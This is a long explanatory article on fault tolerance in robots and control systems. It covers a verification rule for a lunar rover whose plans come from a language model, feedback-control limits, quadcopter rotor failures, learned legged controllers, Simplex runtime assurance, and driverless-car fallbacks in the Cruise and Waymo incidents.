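- A reversible action may go ahead if none of its preconditions is known to be false.
- An irreversible action may go ahead only if all of its preconditions are known to be true.

If a reversible action fails after relying on an unchecked fact, the robot may not guess that fact again and has to measure it. If an irreversible action has undecided preconditions, the robot looks for the cheapest set of measurements that settles them all. With U for the undecided preconditions and c for the cost of a measurement in seconds, it minimises

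c(σ₁) + c(σ₂) + … + c(σₖ),

subject to two conditions. Together the measurements σ₁, …, σₖ must cover U, and each must start before its deadline.

In the lunar example, reading a serial plate takes 5.7 seconds and asking Earth for permission takes 308.5 seconds. Suppose the robot is 612 seconds into the mission, needs to do both, and must start the request by 616.5 seconds. If it read the plate first, it would finish at 617.7 seconds and miss the deadline, so it has to send the request first.

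### A repair on the Moon

A rover is looking after an outpost near the lunar south pole when a power unit trips. The usual remedy is to reset it, but the unit trips again within seconds because a module inside has failed. The inventory lists a spare module, but it turns out to be unusable. The only working modules are in units that are switched on. Removing one permanently damages its connector, so the rover needs permission from Earth, which will soon drop below the horizon.

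A standard pre-written procedure resets the unit three times, then stops and waits for new instructions. Under AKR, the rover tries the reset on the assumption that it will work, which takes only seconds. It then asks Earth for permission and, while waiting, removes the failed module from the tripped unit. That unit has no power, so the step is reversible. When permission arrives, the rover removes a good module, installs it and resets the unit.

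If the flight controllers refuse, or if it is too late to ask, AKR stops in what Huang and colleagues call a certified hold. In three simulated runs, Earth set after 925 seconds, so the rover had to send any request by 616.5 seconds. In two runs, it sent the request in time and the repair was completed. In the third, the planner proposed the request only at 723.5 seconds, so the rover stopped without sending it.

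The hold certifies that no policy requiring verified preconditions could carry out the blocked action during the rest of the mission, but the goal may still be reachable. AKR stops as soon as the planner proposes an irreversible action that the robot cannot check, even if another route exists. For example, if boarding the lift counted as irreversible and nothing could confirm that the lift was safe, the delivery robot would stop when the planner proposed boarding it, even though the ramp was open.

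### What the three theorems guarantee

Huang and colleagues prove one theorem each about safety, cost and completion.

The safety theorem states that the robot never carries out an irreversible action with a false precondition, however bad the planner or the records. It assumes that the trusted initial knowledge is true, that every conclusive measurement is correct, and that actions change only what they can change according to the model. If any other fact can change by itself, the robot must read it immediately before each action. The proof follows the robot's settled facts step by step. They are true at the start, and each measurement adds only true ones, so any precondition that the robot has marked as true is true.

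According to the cost theorem, any policy that waits for verified preconditions must take at least as long as the fastest way to settle them. AKR's set of measurements takes this minimum time unless an ordinary action could settle one of the facts faster. In the runs with the full simulated rover, 17 of the 19 sets of measurements before irreversible actions took exactly the minimum time. The other two took 159.3 and 153.6 seconds when 64.7 might have been enough.

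The completion theorem states that every run ends, with probability 1, either with the goal confirmed or in a certified hold. This requires considerably more:

- The planner finds a valid plan whenever one exists.
- A valid plan exists in every situation that the robot reaches, along with a reversible route to every measurement that is still available.
- Apart from permission from Earth and the facts that the robot reads before every action, each fact has a measurement with no deadline.
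- Every action has some chance of working fully and some chance of giving a conclusive result.

If no action fails, the theorem also limits how many times the robot calls the planner, but the limit is very loose, at more than 1,500 rounds. In 1,000 simulated trials where actions could fail, the median was 4 rounds and the maximum was 25.

No one can prove that a language model always finds a valid plan, so in practice the third theorem is a guide to what could go wrong. The safety theorem does not depend on the planner.

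### Always assuming and always verifying

AKR combines two older ways of acting. FF-Replan plans as if every action had one predictable outcome, and makes a new plan when something unexpected happens. This simple approach won the first international competition for probabilistic planners in 2004. The K-replanner also makes plans from convenient assumptions, but carries out an action only after verifying its preconditions. Huang and colleagues compared the rules for acting, using the same planner for each:

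| Rule | Reversible action | Irreversible action |
|---|---|---|
| FF-Replan | Assume | Assume |
| AKR | Assume, once per fact | Verify |
| K-replanner | Verify | Verify |

Each rule went through 21,000 quick simulated trials with correct measurements and varying error rates for the records and the planner. A hazardous action, meaning an irreversible one with a false precondition, occurred in none of the AKR trials and in about 7% of the FF-Replan trials. The K-replanner trials also had no hazardous actions, as expected, because that rule treats irreversible actions exactly as AKR does.

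False records caused very few of FF-Replan's hazardous actions. Across all its trials, including those with measurement errors, 2,033 contained such an action. In 1,405 of these the false precondition had never been checked, in 616 an earlier check had been inconclusive, and in the other 12 the cause was a false record.

Huang and colleagues also ran a detailed physical simulation in which a language model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, made the plans. In 58 runs under AKR, an irreversible action with an unchecked precondition came up 23 times. Nineteen of these came from the model's plans, and the experimenters inserted the other four. AKR withheld all 23. Under the FF-Replan rule, 21 such actions came up in 36 runs. The rover carried out all of them, and eight were hazardous. In six of those eight, the rover put cargo down on an occupied stand, and the cargo ended up on the ground, where the rover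 could not pick it up.

AKR's caution added little time compared with verifying everything. On nine harder missions, the median AKR run took 1.10 times as long as the fastest successful run on the same mission, compared with 1.50 times under the K-replanner rule. Little of this difference came from the extra measurements themselves, since measurements before reversible actions took only 69 seconds over 27 runs under the K-replanner rule. Most of the extra time went on getting into position for them, and the median run needed 32 physical actions instead of 24.

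Requiring the rover to verify everything can make verification impossible. In some trials, the K-replanner rule left the rover unsure what its gripper was holding. The rover could not read a serial plate until its gripper was empty, and it could not put the item down until it knew a stand was free, which it could learn only by reading the plate there. Under AKR, the rover could try putting the item down anyway.

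The comparison with FF-Replan is less clear. Its median ratio was 1.13, close to AKR's, but its median run took 801 seconds against AKR's 991. The largest difference was on a delivery where the records listed three items in swapped locations. AKR needed a 5.7-second plate reading before the handover, but the rover had already picked up the cargo. Putting it back, reading the plate and picking it up again took more than 480 seconds. The cost theorem covers the reading but not the actions needed to make it possible, so a planner should schedule such checks before the robot picks up cargo.

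AKR completed 20 of 21 runs on missions with faults that the pre-written procedures did not cover, while those procedures completed none. This advantage came mostly from the language model, which found the cause and the remedy. On the nine harder missions, the same model completed 25 of 27 runs under AKR, 25 under the K-replanner rule and 24 under the FF-Replan rule. After engineers diagnosed the faults and revised the procedures, the better of the two procedural systems completed all six missions covered by its revisions. On routine deliveries, the procedures took about 470 seconds, compared with 1,201 for AKR. The mission clock stopped while the model was running, so these times exclude its computation, which took a median of 744 seconds per run under AKR.

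### When measurements are wrong

The safety theorem no longer applies if a conclusive measurement can be wrong. To measure the effect of such errors, Huang and colleagues randomly flipped a share of the measured values. AKR took no hazardous actions in 5,000 trials with error rates of up to 2%. Hazardous actions occurred in 2 trials in 1,000 at a 5% error rate and 4 in 1,000 at 10%. Hazardous actions were rare because an error is dangerous only if it makes a false precondition of an irreversible action look true.

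In the detailed simulation, 0.72% of the measured values were wrong, well below 2%, but some sensors were less reliable than this average. The reading that shows whether the gripper is holding something was wrong in 3 of 64 cases. The 58 runs without a hazardous action are also limited evidence by themselves, since if the true rate were 5% per run, 58 runs would still include no hazardous actions about one time in twenty.

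The random errors were also independent of one another, which is the easier case. A low sun that hides the same label from every camera angle could make several measurements wrong at once, and Huang and colleagues leave such errors to future work. The delivery robot has the same problem if the lift's display reads 2 on the first floor, because reading the display again would not help. Before handing over the parcel, the robot should check the number on the office door, which a fault in the lift does not affect.

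AKR can leave a fact undecided when a sensor's reading is inconclusive. For example, only 41% of the judgments after removing a module were conclusive, but none of those was wrong. Requiring a yes-or-no output from each sensor would produce more answers, including more wrong ones.

### Who decides what is irreversible

The designers decide which operations are irreversible before the robot is deployed. For the lunar rover, Huang and colleagues list two: removing a module from a unit that is switched on, and handing over cargo at its destination, where it locks into place. Removing a module from an unpowered unit uses the same arm movement but is reversible, so the rover reads the power state before every action.

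Leaving an action out of the class removes its protection, while adding too many actions brings back the K-replanner's delays and dead ends. The definition excludes actions that are only sometimes irreversible, because it is based on what an action does when it works as intended. Picking things up and putting them down counted as reversible, but the rover dropped an item in 10 of 196 attempts. Five AKR runs ended with an item on the ground and the planner giving up. Similarly, the robot can normally ride a lift back down, but not if the lift sticks between floors.

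AKR also doesn't depend on how likely a precondition is to be false. Suppose checking the office door takes 10 seconds and a parcel left on the wrong floor arrives a day late. If the robot is on the wrong floor one time in 100, the check prevents an average of 14 minutes of delay, but if that happens one time in 100,000, it prevents less than a second. AKR requires the check in both cases. This rule is useful when nobody knows the probabilities, but it wastes time when they are known to be tiny and the check is slow.

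Under this definition, an action that only loses time also counts as reversible. A robot can walk to the lift and back, so the trip is reversible, but if it has 13 minutes for the delivery, the trip leaves too little time to use the ramp. A similar problem occurred on the Moon in the run where the planner did not ask for permission until 723.5 seconds. Adding the clock to the state would not solve this, because no action could then be undone and AKR would have to verify everything. A better test for such cases is whether the goal would still be reachable if the assumption proved false. Multi-tier planning uses the same condition to keep lesser goals within reach.

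## How fast a feedback controller can be and still survive a failure

Unlike a lunar rover, which can stop and wait for permission from Earth, a drone falls within seconds if it stops correcting its tilt. Its controller therefore has to keep working while something is broken. For such controllers, engineers can prove how much protecting against one failure increases exposure to another.

### Feedback, gain and stability

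A feedback controller repeatedly measures how far a quantity is from its target and pushes it back. The gain is the size of the push for a given deviation. The system is stable if deviations die away.

Feedback can reduce the effect of disturbances, make good systems from bad components and stabilize unstable systems, according to Lund University's *Feedback Fundamentals* (2020). The two drawbacks it lists are that feedback passes measurement noise into the system and can itself cause instability.

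For example, hot water in a shower takes a few seconds to arrive, so if someone turns the tap sharply at every change, the water keeps swinging between too hot and too cold. Smaller turns, which amount to a lower gain, let the temperature settle.

### Two actuators and a delay

Suppose a deviation x grows at rate a unless something corrects it, like the tilt of a pole balanced on its end. Two identical actuators push it back, each supplying half of the total gain k. They act on a measurement that is τ old, a delay the designer did not model:

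dx/dt = a × x(t) − k × x(t − τ).

Without a delay, the deviation shrinks whenever k is greater than a. With a delay, the pushes arrive late and the deviation may swing back and forth. At the edge of stability, the swings keep a constant size and have some frequency ω. Putting such a swing into the equation gives two conditions:

a = k cos(ωτ) and ω = k sin(ωτ).

Squaring and adding them gives ω² = k² − a². The system is therefore stable if k is greater than a and the delay is below

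arccos(a/k) / √(k² − a²).

With time measured so that a = 1, the limits are:

| Total gain k | Longest delay, both actuators working | Longest delay, one actuator dead |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.75 | None: the deviation grows |
| 2 | 0.60 | None: the deviation never dies away |
| 4 | 0.34 | 0.60 |
| 8 | 0.18 | 0.34 |

A controller with k = 2 tolerates a fairly long delay but fails if one actuator dies. A controller with k = 4 survives the loss of one actuator, but while both work it tolerates only a little more than half as much delay as the first controller. At a delay of 0.5, the controller with k = 4 is unstable while both actuators work and becomes stable when one dies.

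No choice of gain avoids this tradeoff. The system can survive the loss of either actuator only if k is greater than 2, which keeps the tolerable delay below 0.60. Adding actuators eases the tradeoff: with four, the system survives the loss of one if k is above 4/3, which allows delays of up to 0.82. However, the extra propellers on six- and eight-propeller drones add structural weight and reduce the useful payload, according to Robohub's *Quadrocopter failsafe algorithm recovery after propeller loss*.

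### Bode's sensitivity integral

Hendrik Bode found a more general limit, which applies to every linear controller. It concerns the sensitivity S(ω), which is the effect of a disturbance at frequency ω with feedback divided by its effect without feedback. If L(ω) describes how a signal changes in one trip around the loop, then S = 1/(1 + L). Feedback reduces the effect of disturbances at frequencies where |S| is below 1 and amplifies it where |S| is above 1.

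Stein (2003), in *Respect the Unstable*, a lecture first given in 1989, states the law as

∫ ln |S(ω)| dω = π × (sum of the system's growth rates),

where the integral runs over all frequencies from zero to infinity. The growth rates are those of the deviations that grow without control, so the right-hand side is zero for a system that is stable by itself. In that case, any improvement at some frequencies requires an equal deterioration, on a logarithmic scale, at others. If the system is unstable by itself, the deterioration must exceed the improvement. Stein calls the conserved quantity "dirt" and compares the designer to a ditch digger, who can move dirt but never get rid of it.

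Stein points out that real hardware behaves predictably only up to some frequency, the available bandwidth. Above it, the designer can count only on the loop's response fading away, so nearly all the dirt has to fit below it. Without this limit, the designer could spread the dirt so thinly over an infinite range of frequencies that it did no harm.

The law also needs a correction term if the loop's response falls off only in proportion to 1/ω, as Chen notes in *Principles of feedback design*. This happens in the two-actuator system without a delay, where feedback with k = 4 reduces disturbances at every frequency. Any delay, however short, removes the correction term and returns the integral to π.

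Stein uses the law to explain why short sticks are hard to balance on a hand. A stick of length ℓ falls at a rate of p = √(g/ℓ), where g is the acceleration due to gravity. If the dirt is spread evenly over an available bandwidth Ω, the sensitivity there is

exp(πp/Ω).

A person can respond reliably up to about 2 cycles per second, or 12.6 radians per second. At that limit, the sensitivity is about 2.2 for a stick of 1 metre, 4.2 for 30 centimetres and 12 for 10 centimetres. The reciprocal of the sensitivity measures how far the loop is from instability, so at a sensitivity of 12, an error of about 8% in the loop's response can make the stick fall.

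### An aircraft at the limit

The X-29, a research aircraft with forward-swept wings, had the same difficulty. At some speeds its pitch diverged at a rate of 6 per second, about as fast as a 1-foot stick falls. Bending of the fuselage and the sampling rate of the computers limited the available bandwidth to about 40 radians per second. The designers wanted good performance up to 3 radians per second. For a controller that reduces disturbances up to frequency Ω₁ and spreads the cost evenly above it, the integral gives a peak sensitivity of

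exp((πp + Ω₁)/Ω) = exp((6π + 3)/40) ≈ 1.7.

That corresponds to a phase margin of about 35 degrees. (The phase margin is the extra lag that would make the loop unstable, measured in degrees of a 360-degree cycle.) The military standard required 45 degrees. Several teams looked for an acceptable controller but none found one, so the aircraft flew under a special exemption.

In this formula, Ω₁ represents how ambitious the control design is. Lowering it to zero would have reduced the peak only to 1.6 and raised the margin only to about 36 degrees. The airframe's instability was the main reason the peak was high and the margin low. Stein's rule of thumb is that the available bandwidth should be at least ten times the growth rate, and the X-29's was less than seven times.

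The integral does not account for limits on how hard an actuator can push. Suppose each of the two actuators can supply a push of at most 1. Together they can correct any deviation below 2, but if one fails, a deviation above 1 grows whatever the gain. Limits on an actuator's speed have a similar effect. A prototype of the Gripen, a Swedish fighter that was also unstable by design, crashed on landing in 1989. According to press reports that Stein cites, the control laws became unstable when the control surfaces could not move as fast as commanded, although the hardware had not malfunctioned.

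### Optimal controllers with no guaranteed margins

A designer might hope that a mathematically optimal controller would be robust automatically. For one standard kind, the linear-quadratic regulator, this is true. It minimises a weighted sum of squared deviations and squared effort, and it assumes that the controller can measure the whole state exactly. For the two-actuator system without a delay, minimising

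∫ (q x² + u²) dt,

where u is the total push and q is the weight on deviations, gives a gain of k = 1 + √(1 + q). This is above 2 for every positive q, so the optimal controller always survives the loss of one actuator. In general, such a regulator tolerates any loss of up to half its gain and has a phase margin of at least 60 degrees.

Real sensors are noisy and rarely measure the whole state. The standard remedy is to add a Kalman filter, which computes the best estimate of the state from the measurements, and feed that estimate to the regulator. Engineers call this combination an LQG controller. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) showed that it has no guaranteed margins.

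The proof is a counterexample with two state variables. When the weights and noise levels are all 1, the optimal controller becomes unstable if the actuator is 6% stronger than the model assumes, or 8% weaker. Raising both the weight on performance and the assumed disturbances to 10,000 shrinks the 6% limit to about 0.01%. A more ambitious specification can therefore remove almost all of the margin, and this does not show up in the calculation that produces the controller. Doyle advised checking the margins of every design.

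Doyle also proposed making the filter deliberately suboptimal by designing it for disturbances that don't exist. In the same example, assuming very large disturbances at the actuator (an intensity of 1,000,000) lets the controller tolerate a sixfold rise or a 48% fall in the actuator's strength. But the estimate then follows the measurements more closely, including their noise.

Robust control, which developed in the following years, treats model errors as part of the design problem. The designer specifies a family of possible systems and looks for one controller that stabilises them all. Similarly, a strong policy has to succeed against every environment strategy.

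The basic test uses T = 1 − S. If the real response differs from the model by a relative error of at most w(ω), the loop stays stable as long as

|T(ω)| × w(ω) < 1 at every frequency.

A delay of τ causes a relative error of at most ωτ at frequency ω. For the two-actuator system, the test therefore guarantees stability for delays below 1/k, which is 0.5 when k = 2 and 0.25 when k = 4. The exact limits are 0.60 and 0.34. The test's limits are lower because it covers every error of that size, not only delays. Bode's law still applies, and Stein complains that modern design methods often hide its limits without removing them.

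### One controller for every failure, or detect and switch

Passive fault tolerance uses a single controller that works whether or not a listed failure has happened. The two-actuator controller with k = 4 is an example. Active fault tolerance detects the failure and then changes the controller.

An active version could start with k = 1.5, which tolerates a delay of 0.75. If an actuator fails, the total gain drops to 0.75 and the deviation grows at a rate of 0.25. Once the controller has identified the failed actuator, it doubles the gain of the other one, which restores stability. If the loop's own delay is negligible and detection takes 2 time units, the deviation grows by 65% before the controller responds. If detection takes 10, the deviation grows twelvefold, which is probably more than one actuator can correct. The passive version avoids this growth, but it tolerates less than half as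 much delay while both actuators work.

Silent failures in the controller's own computers need a different kind of detection. Stein describes the usual arrangement, in which several copies of the hardware vote. It takes 2f + 1 copies to outvote f faulty ones. Voting fails if all the copies contain the same design error, so the X-29 also carried three backup channels with simpler control laws. The Airbus A320 uses two brands of processor and four separately written programs.

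### Flying without all the propellers

A quadcopter has four propellers, two turning in each direction so that their twisting forces cancel. If one stops, the other three can't both keep the vehicle level and stop it from turning. In *Stability and control of a quadrocopter* (2014), Mueller and D'Andrea solved this by giving up control of the heading. The vehicle spins freely, at a rate set by the balance between the propellers' twist and air resistance. The controller keeps the spin axis pointing in the right direction and tilts it to move the vehicle sideways.

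When a quadcopter has two opposite propellers left, each carries half the weight and the vehicle hovers on the spot. With only one left, part of the thrust always points sideways, so the vehicle flies in a small circle. Mueller and D'Andrea flew quadcopters after the loss of one propeller and of two opposite propellers, but tested the loss of three only in simulation. Each case has its own precomputed equilibrium, so the controller needs input identifying which propellers have failed.

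Ke, Cai and Quan (2022), in *Uniform Passive Fault-Tolerant Control of a Quadcopter*, removed this requirement. Their controller compares the forces it commanded with the motion that followed, and treats any difference as a disturbance to cancel. It flew the quadcopter outdoors on the same settings with one, two or three propellers stopped, using only GPS and onboard sensors. The quadcopter spun at about 23 radians per second (nearly four turns per second) with one propeller stopped, and at about 42 radians per second with three stopped.

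The method cannot stabilise the vehicle after the loss of certain neighbouring pairs of propellers, because the remaining two propellers slow the spin that stability depends on. The vehicle can survive the loss of two or three propellers only if they fail one after another, because it must already be spinning. Ke and colleagues suggest the passive controller as a backup for when fault information arrives too late or is wrong.

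Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rotor-Failure-Aware Quadrotors Flight in Unknown Environments*, took the active approach and concentrated on fast detection. A stopped motor shows up in its measured speed, while a lost propeller shows up as thrust that doesn't match the command. During take-off, sudden acceleration or rotation gives the failure away. In simulation, they compared their detector with an earlier one, using the same type of controller for both:

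| Situation | Earlier detector | New detector |
|---|---|---|
| Propeller lost while flying a figure of eight | 0.253 s, 60% success | 0.184 s, 90% success |
| Motor stopped while flying a figure of eight | 0.225 s, 70% success | 0.028 s, 100% success |
| Propeller lost during take-off | 0.195 s, crash | 0.020 s, success |

Each percentage comes from 20 flights, so the difference between 90% and 60% is only six flights. The take-off result is more striking, because a delay of a fifth of a second was already too long. The passive controller of Ke and colleagues also crashed in the take-off tests, although it doesn't wait for a detector. Its disturbance estimate still needs time to build up, and a vehicle just above the ground has almost no height to lose.

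In a physical test, an experimenter jammed a propeller of a hovering quadcopter with a wooden stick. The system detected the stopped motor within 27 milliseconds. The quadcopter dropped from a height of 1 metre to 0.45 metres, then climbed back. With one propeller removed, it flew between trees in an unfamiliar forest at 0.8 metres per second, through gaps less than 1 metre wide. Metal or plastic plates on the landing gear slowed the quadcopter's spin enough for its laser scanner to work.

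After a failure, Zhou and colleagues' route planner also switches to a lower acceleration limit, calculated as if only two propellers could provide thrust. The system does not handle the loss of two propellers, which the passive controller survived in hover.

Newer work adds proofs. *Quasi-Static Fault-Tolerant Feedback Control of a Quadrotor under Rotor Failure* (2026) gives a controller that provably brings a quadrotor with one failed rotor to a given path and keeps it there. In *Quasi-Static Fault-Tolerant Feedback Control of a Quadrotor Carrying a Slung Payload*, Al Lawati and Akhtar (2026) extend the idea in simulation to a quadrotor with a load hanging below it. Both controllers are designed for a quadrotor that has already lost the rotor, so neither proof covers the moments before the failure is detected.

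### When an actuator works against the controller

A broken actuator can stop working or push in the wrong direction. After the Nauka module docked with the International Space Station, a software failure fired the module's thrusters, and the station lost control of its orientation for 45 minutes. Other thrusters eventually countered the push until the module ran out of fuel.

Bouvier and Ornik (2022), in *Resilience of Linear Systems to Partial Loss of Control Authority*, study what control remains after this kind of failure. They assume that the faulty actuator can produce any output within its normal range and that the working actuators must counteract it. A net push z remains available if, for every unwanted push w from the faulty actuator, the working actuators can produce z − w.

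In the two-actuator system, each actuator can push with a force of up to 1 in either direction. If one is dead, the other can still supply a force of 1. But if one is out of control, the other needs its full strength to cancel it, so no force is left to control the system. With three actuators, the two working ones have a combined force of 2 and need 1 to cancel the faulty one, which leaves 1. Surviving an actuator that is out of control therefore takes one more actuator than surviving a dead one.

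Bouvier and Ornik applied the test to a model of a fighter jet with ten actuators. Any nine of them could overpower the tenth, unless the tenth was one of the two that steer the engine's thrust. The jet is also unstable by itself, so even when the nine can overpower the tenth, the jet can recover only from states close to normal flight.

In a second example, a controller cools three offices by about 1°C, which takes 42.5 seconds in the model. If a worker overrides it by opening and closing the door and window of one office, cooling can take up to 110.5 seconds, 2.6 times as long. If the worker takes over the central heating and cooling instead, it can take up to 4.7 times as long. These ratios may be higher for other starting temperatures, but the proved limits are 6 in the first case and 10 in the second.

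These results assume that sensors immediately report every actuator's output, including the faulty one's, so the failure must be visible to the controller. They also assume that the controller reacts instantly, so they don't cover the kind of delay that made high gains dangerous in the two-actuator system. *Approximate Energetic Resilience of Nonlinear Systems under Partial Loss of Control Authority* (2025) extends this work to nonlinear systems.

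### Learned controllers on damaged robots

Walking robots are hard to describe with simple equations, and many of their controllers now come from reinforcement learning in simulation. The choice between passive and active methods arises here too.

In *Mixture-of-Experts RL for Fault-Tolerant Legged Locomotion*, Turrisi, Pali and colleagues (2026) built an active controller for a four-legged robot. One neural network uses the recent motion of the joints and body to identify which legs have failed, and the controller then activates a specialist network trained for that failure. They used 8,192 simulated robots to compare this controller with a single network trained on all the failures. The two did about equally well when no leg had failed, and the specialists' advantage was largest when both hind legs had failed and the robot had to drag itself along. Specialists with 32 units per layer roughly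 matched a single network with 128.

On a real Unitree Go2, the controller crossed rocky ground on four legs and on three, and flat ground using only the front legs. A drawback is that each added failure would leave fewer simulated robots to train each specialist. With 16,384 robots and four conditions, each specialist learned from about 4,096.

Some learned controllers also cope with kinds of damage they weren't trained on. *FT-WBC* (2026) describes a legged robot with an arm, trained with weakened motors and then tested in simulation with locked joints. It stayed upright in 91.1% of trials on average over six locked joints, and locked calf joints were the hardest. When the robot had no fault estimator, its legs lagged behind their commands. *Learning Fault-Tolerant Locomotion with Adaptive Gait Timing* (2026) says that many earlier controllers used rewards tailored to particular failures,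 which can produce stiff or unnatural gaits, and that most walked without seeing the terrain.

Liu, Pathak and Agarwal (2025), in *LocoFormer*, went furthest in avoiding a list of failures. They trained one controller on about 100,000 simulated robots with randomly generated bodies and gave it a memory of up to about 18 seconds, where earlier controllers used a few tenths of a second. It receives no description of the robot and has to adapt from what happens when it moves. They then tried it on real robots with damage that it had not met in training:

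| Damage | What happened |
|---|---|
| One knee of a four-legged robot locked | Tipped forwards, then walked on three legs after 2–3 seconds |
| Lower legs cut off | Stepped on the spot, then walked after 7–8 seconds |
| Walking on two legs with no ankle motors | Fell at first, then walked steadily on the third attempt |

These are individual demonstrations without success rates, and training took about 500 times as much computation as training a controller specialised for one robot. The controller also needs time to gather evidence, and the robot may fall in the meantime. A small walking robot can usually get up and try again, but the quadcopter taking off had less than a fifth of a second.

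## Falling back to a simpler controller, a safe stop or human help

Nobody can prove that a learned controller like LocoFormer's will cope with the next kind of damage. Engineers often find that the controller that performs best is too complex to verify. The Simplex architecture lets a system use it alongside a controller that performs worse but can be verified.

### The Simplex architecture

Lui Sha described the architecture in a 2001 paper, "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". Crenshaw (2008) calls it a way to combine two algorithms so that a system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

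Sorting a list is a simple example. A program can use a fast but untested method, then check that the result is in order and that nothing is missing. If the check fails or the method takes too long, the program sorts the list again with a slow method proved correct. The list comes out sorted however bad the fast method is.

A car can't undo a crash and try again, so the switch has to happen while the simple method can still help. A Simplex controller for a physical system has three parts:

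- an ambitious controller, which normally runs the system,
- a simple, trusted controller, which can keep the system safe from any state in a known region, and
- a monitor, which switches to the simple controller when the system is about to leave that region.

The safety argument depends only on the monitor, the simple controller and the calculation of the region, so the ambitious controller could be a neural network that nobody understands. *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, Foo's set of slides on Sha's paper, says that such a simple and reliable core matters more for reliability than having many different designs.

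Engineers now call this kind of protection runtime assurance. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) recommends it for cars and drones that use large neural networks, because nobody can yet fully verify such systems before they go into service. The ambitious controller operates the vehicle only while the safety conditions hold. Besides switching controllers, the paper describes shielding, which leaves the ambitious controller in charge but rejects or changes any action that would take the system out of the safe region.

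### When a car has to brake

Suppose a car is travelling towards an obstacle at speed v, and the simple controller does nothing but brake. If it takes t seconds to react and then slows the car at a rate b, the car needs a distance of

v × t + v² / (2b).

At 20 m/s, with a reaction time of half a second and braking at 5 m/s², the car needs 10 + 40 = 50 metres to stop. The monitor must switch before the obstacle is closer than that. If it checks ten times a second, the car moves 2 metres between checks, so the monitor should switch at the first check that finds the obstacle within 52 metres.

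Now suppose a fault halves the braking to 2.5 m/s². The car needs 10 + 80 = 90 metres to stop. If the monitor still switches at 50 metres, the car hits the obstacle at about 14 m/s. The monitor and the simple controller have both worked as designed, but the guarantee assumed full braking.

The designer could assume weak brakes all the time or measure the braking and adjust the distance after a fault, which is the choice between passive and active fault tolerance. Either way, weaker brakes limit how the car can drive:

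| Braking | Switching distance at 20 m/s | Highest safe speed if the car can see 50 metres ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s² | 50 metres | 20 m/s |
| 2.5 m/s² | 90 metres | 14.6 m/s |

A shield could enforce the speed limit in the last column without taking over the driving.

Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction*, address the same limit for mobile robots. The main controller can operate only within the fallback's certified region, so they prepare several fallback controllers in advance. While the robot is moving, their system computes a safe region for the current context and can switch between the fallbacks to recover faster. The system kept the robot safe in tests with deliberate faults.

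A larger region doesn't help if the same fault disables both controllers. For example, an emergency brake that relies on the main controller's camera won't respond to anything the camera misses. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) points out that a backup has fewer failure modes in common with the main controller if it uses different algorithms or sensors.

### The minimal risk condition

A driverless car's usual fallback is to stop. Its designers prepare this lesser goal in advance, like the lower tiers of a multi-tier plan. SAE J3016, the standard that defines the levels of driving automation, calls the intended result a minimal risk condition.

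Koopman (2024) explains in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that, despite the name "minimal risk condition", the standard requires only a "stable stopped" condition that reduces the risk of a crash. The remaining risk need not be minimal. Smith has been pushing for four years to add a minimum requirement. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith argues that a car that simply pauses in an active lane, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs in level 3, which requires a person ready to take over, rather than level 4, which does not.

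A collision in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 shows how much can depend on the choice of fallback. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked but ran over her. Koopman reconstructs what happened next from the reports that Cruise commissioned:

| Time after impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 1.8 seconds | The car stops, then almost immediately starts to pull over with the pedestrian underneath |
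| Within 5 seconds | Remote staff connect and see that the car is already pulling over |
| 5.8 seconds | The software detects a slipping wheel and starts to slow the car |
| 8.8 seconds | The car comes to rest |

The car dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 miles per hour. Without the wheel slip, it might have gone on for 100 feet.

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that the software chose between pulling over and staying still according to the type of collision. It classified this collision as a side impact, so it chose to pull over. According to Koopman, that classification relied on the car's tracking of objects just before the impact, and the car had already lost track of the pedestrian. The same weakness in perception therefore affected both the driving and the choice of fallback.

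Pulling over is safe only if nobody is under the car, and nothing confirmed this before the car moved. The rule for the lunar rover would have required such a check if the designers had classed the manoeuvre as irreversible. Koopman argues that the car should at least have waited for remote staff to approve any further movement. Cruise estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles, and recalled the software in all 950 of its driverless systems. It reported that the car would have stayed still with the updated software.

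Staying still isn't always safe, since a car may have stopped on a railway crossing or in front of a fire engine. Waiting for approval works only if somebody is free to give it.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic signals across the area went dark. Waymo's robotaxis are designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns, according to the company's *Autonomously navigating the real world*. In some cases, though, a car requests confirmation from a remote assistance agent before it crosses. Waymo introduced these requests as a precaution when it had few cars, and they had worked well in smaller power cuts.

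The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the requests arrived faster than the agents could answer them. In a filing to the state's utilities regulator, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They had no notable problems for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose well above their usual level, and some cars waited at intersections for an answer. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m.

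The filing reports 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. In more than 96% of them, the car eventually drove on by itself. Some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. According to SFCTA, the county transportation authority, somebody had to retrieve at least 63 cars.

Even a few stopped cars can do serious harm in the wrong place. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes an ambulance that arrived 40 minutes late because a Waymo car was in its way, and two fires where Waymo cars delayed the fire crews. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times. One dispatcher spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold.

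Suspending the service didn't clear the streets at once. The city received the most reports between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had stopped offering rides.

Experts interviewed for Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) suspected that the cars had lost their mobile connection to the remote agents. Smith also suggested that the cars might have rejected the agents' advice, or that Waymo had managed the queue of requests badly. Waymo itself blames the backlog of requests.

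### How a help desk falls behind

This can happen even if each car rarely needs help. Suppose 800 cars share 10 remote agents, and each request takes an agent 1 minute, so the agents can handle 10 requests a minute. On an ordinary day, each car makes one request every 200 minutes, so an average of 4 requests arrive each minute. If the requests are independent, more than 10 arrive in only about one minute in 350, and the agents soon catch up.

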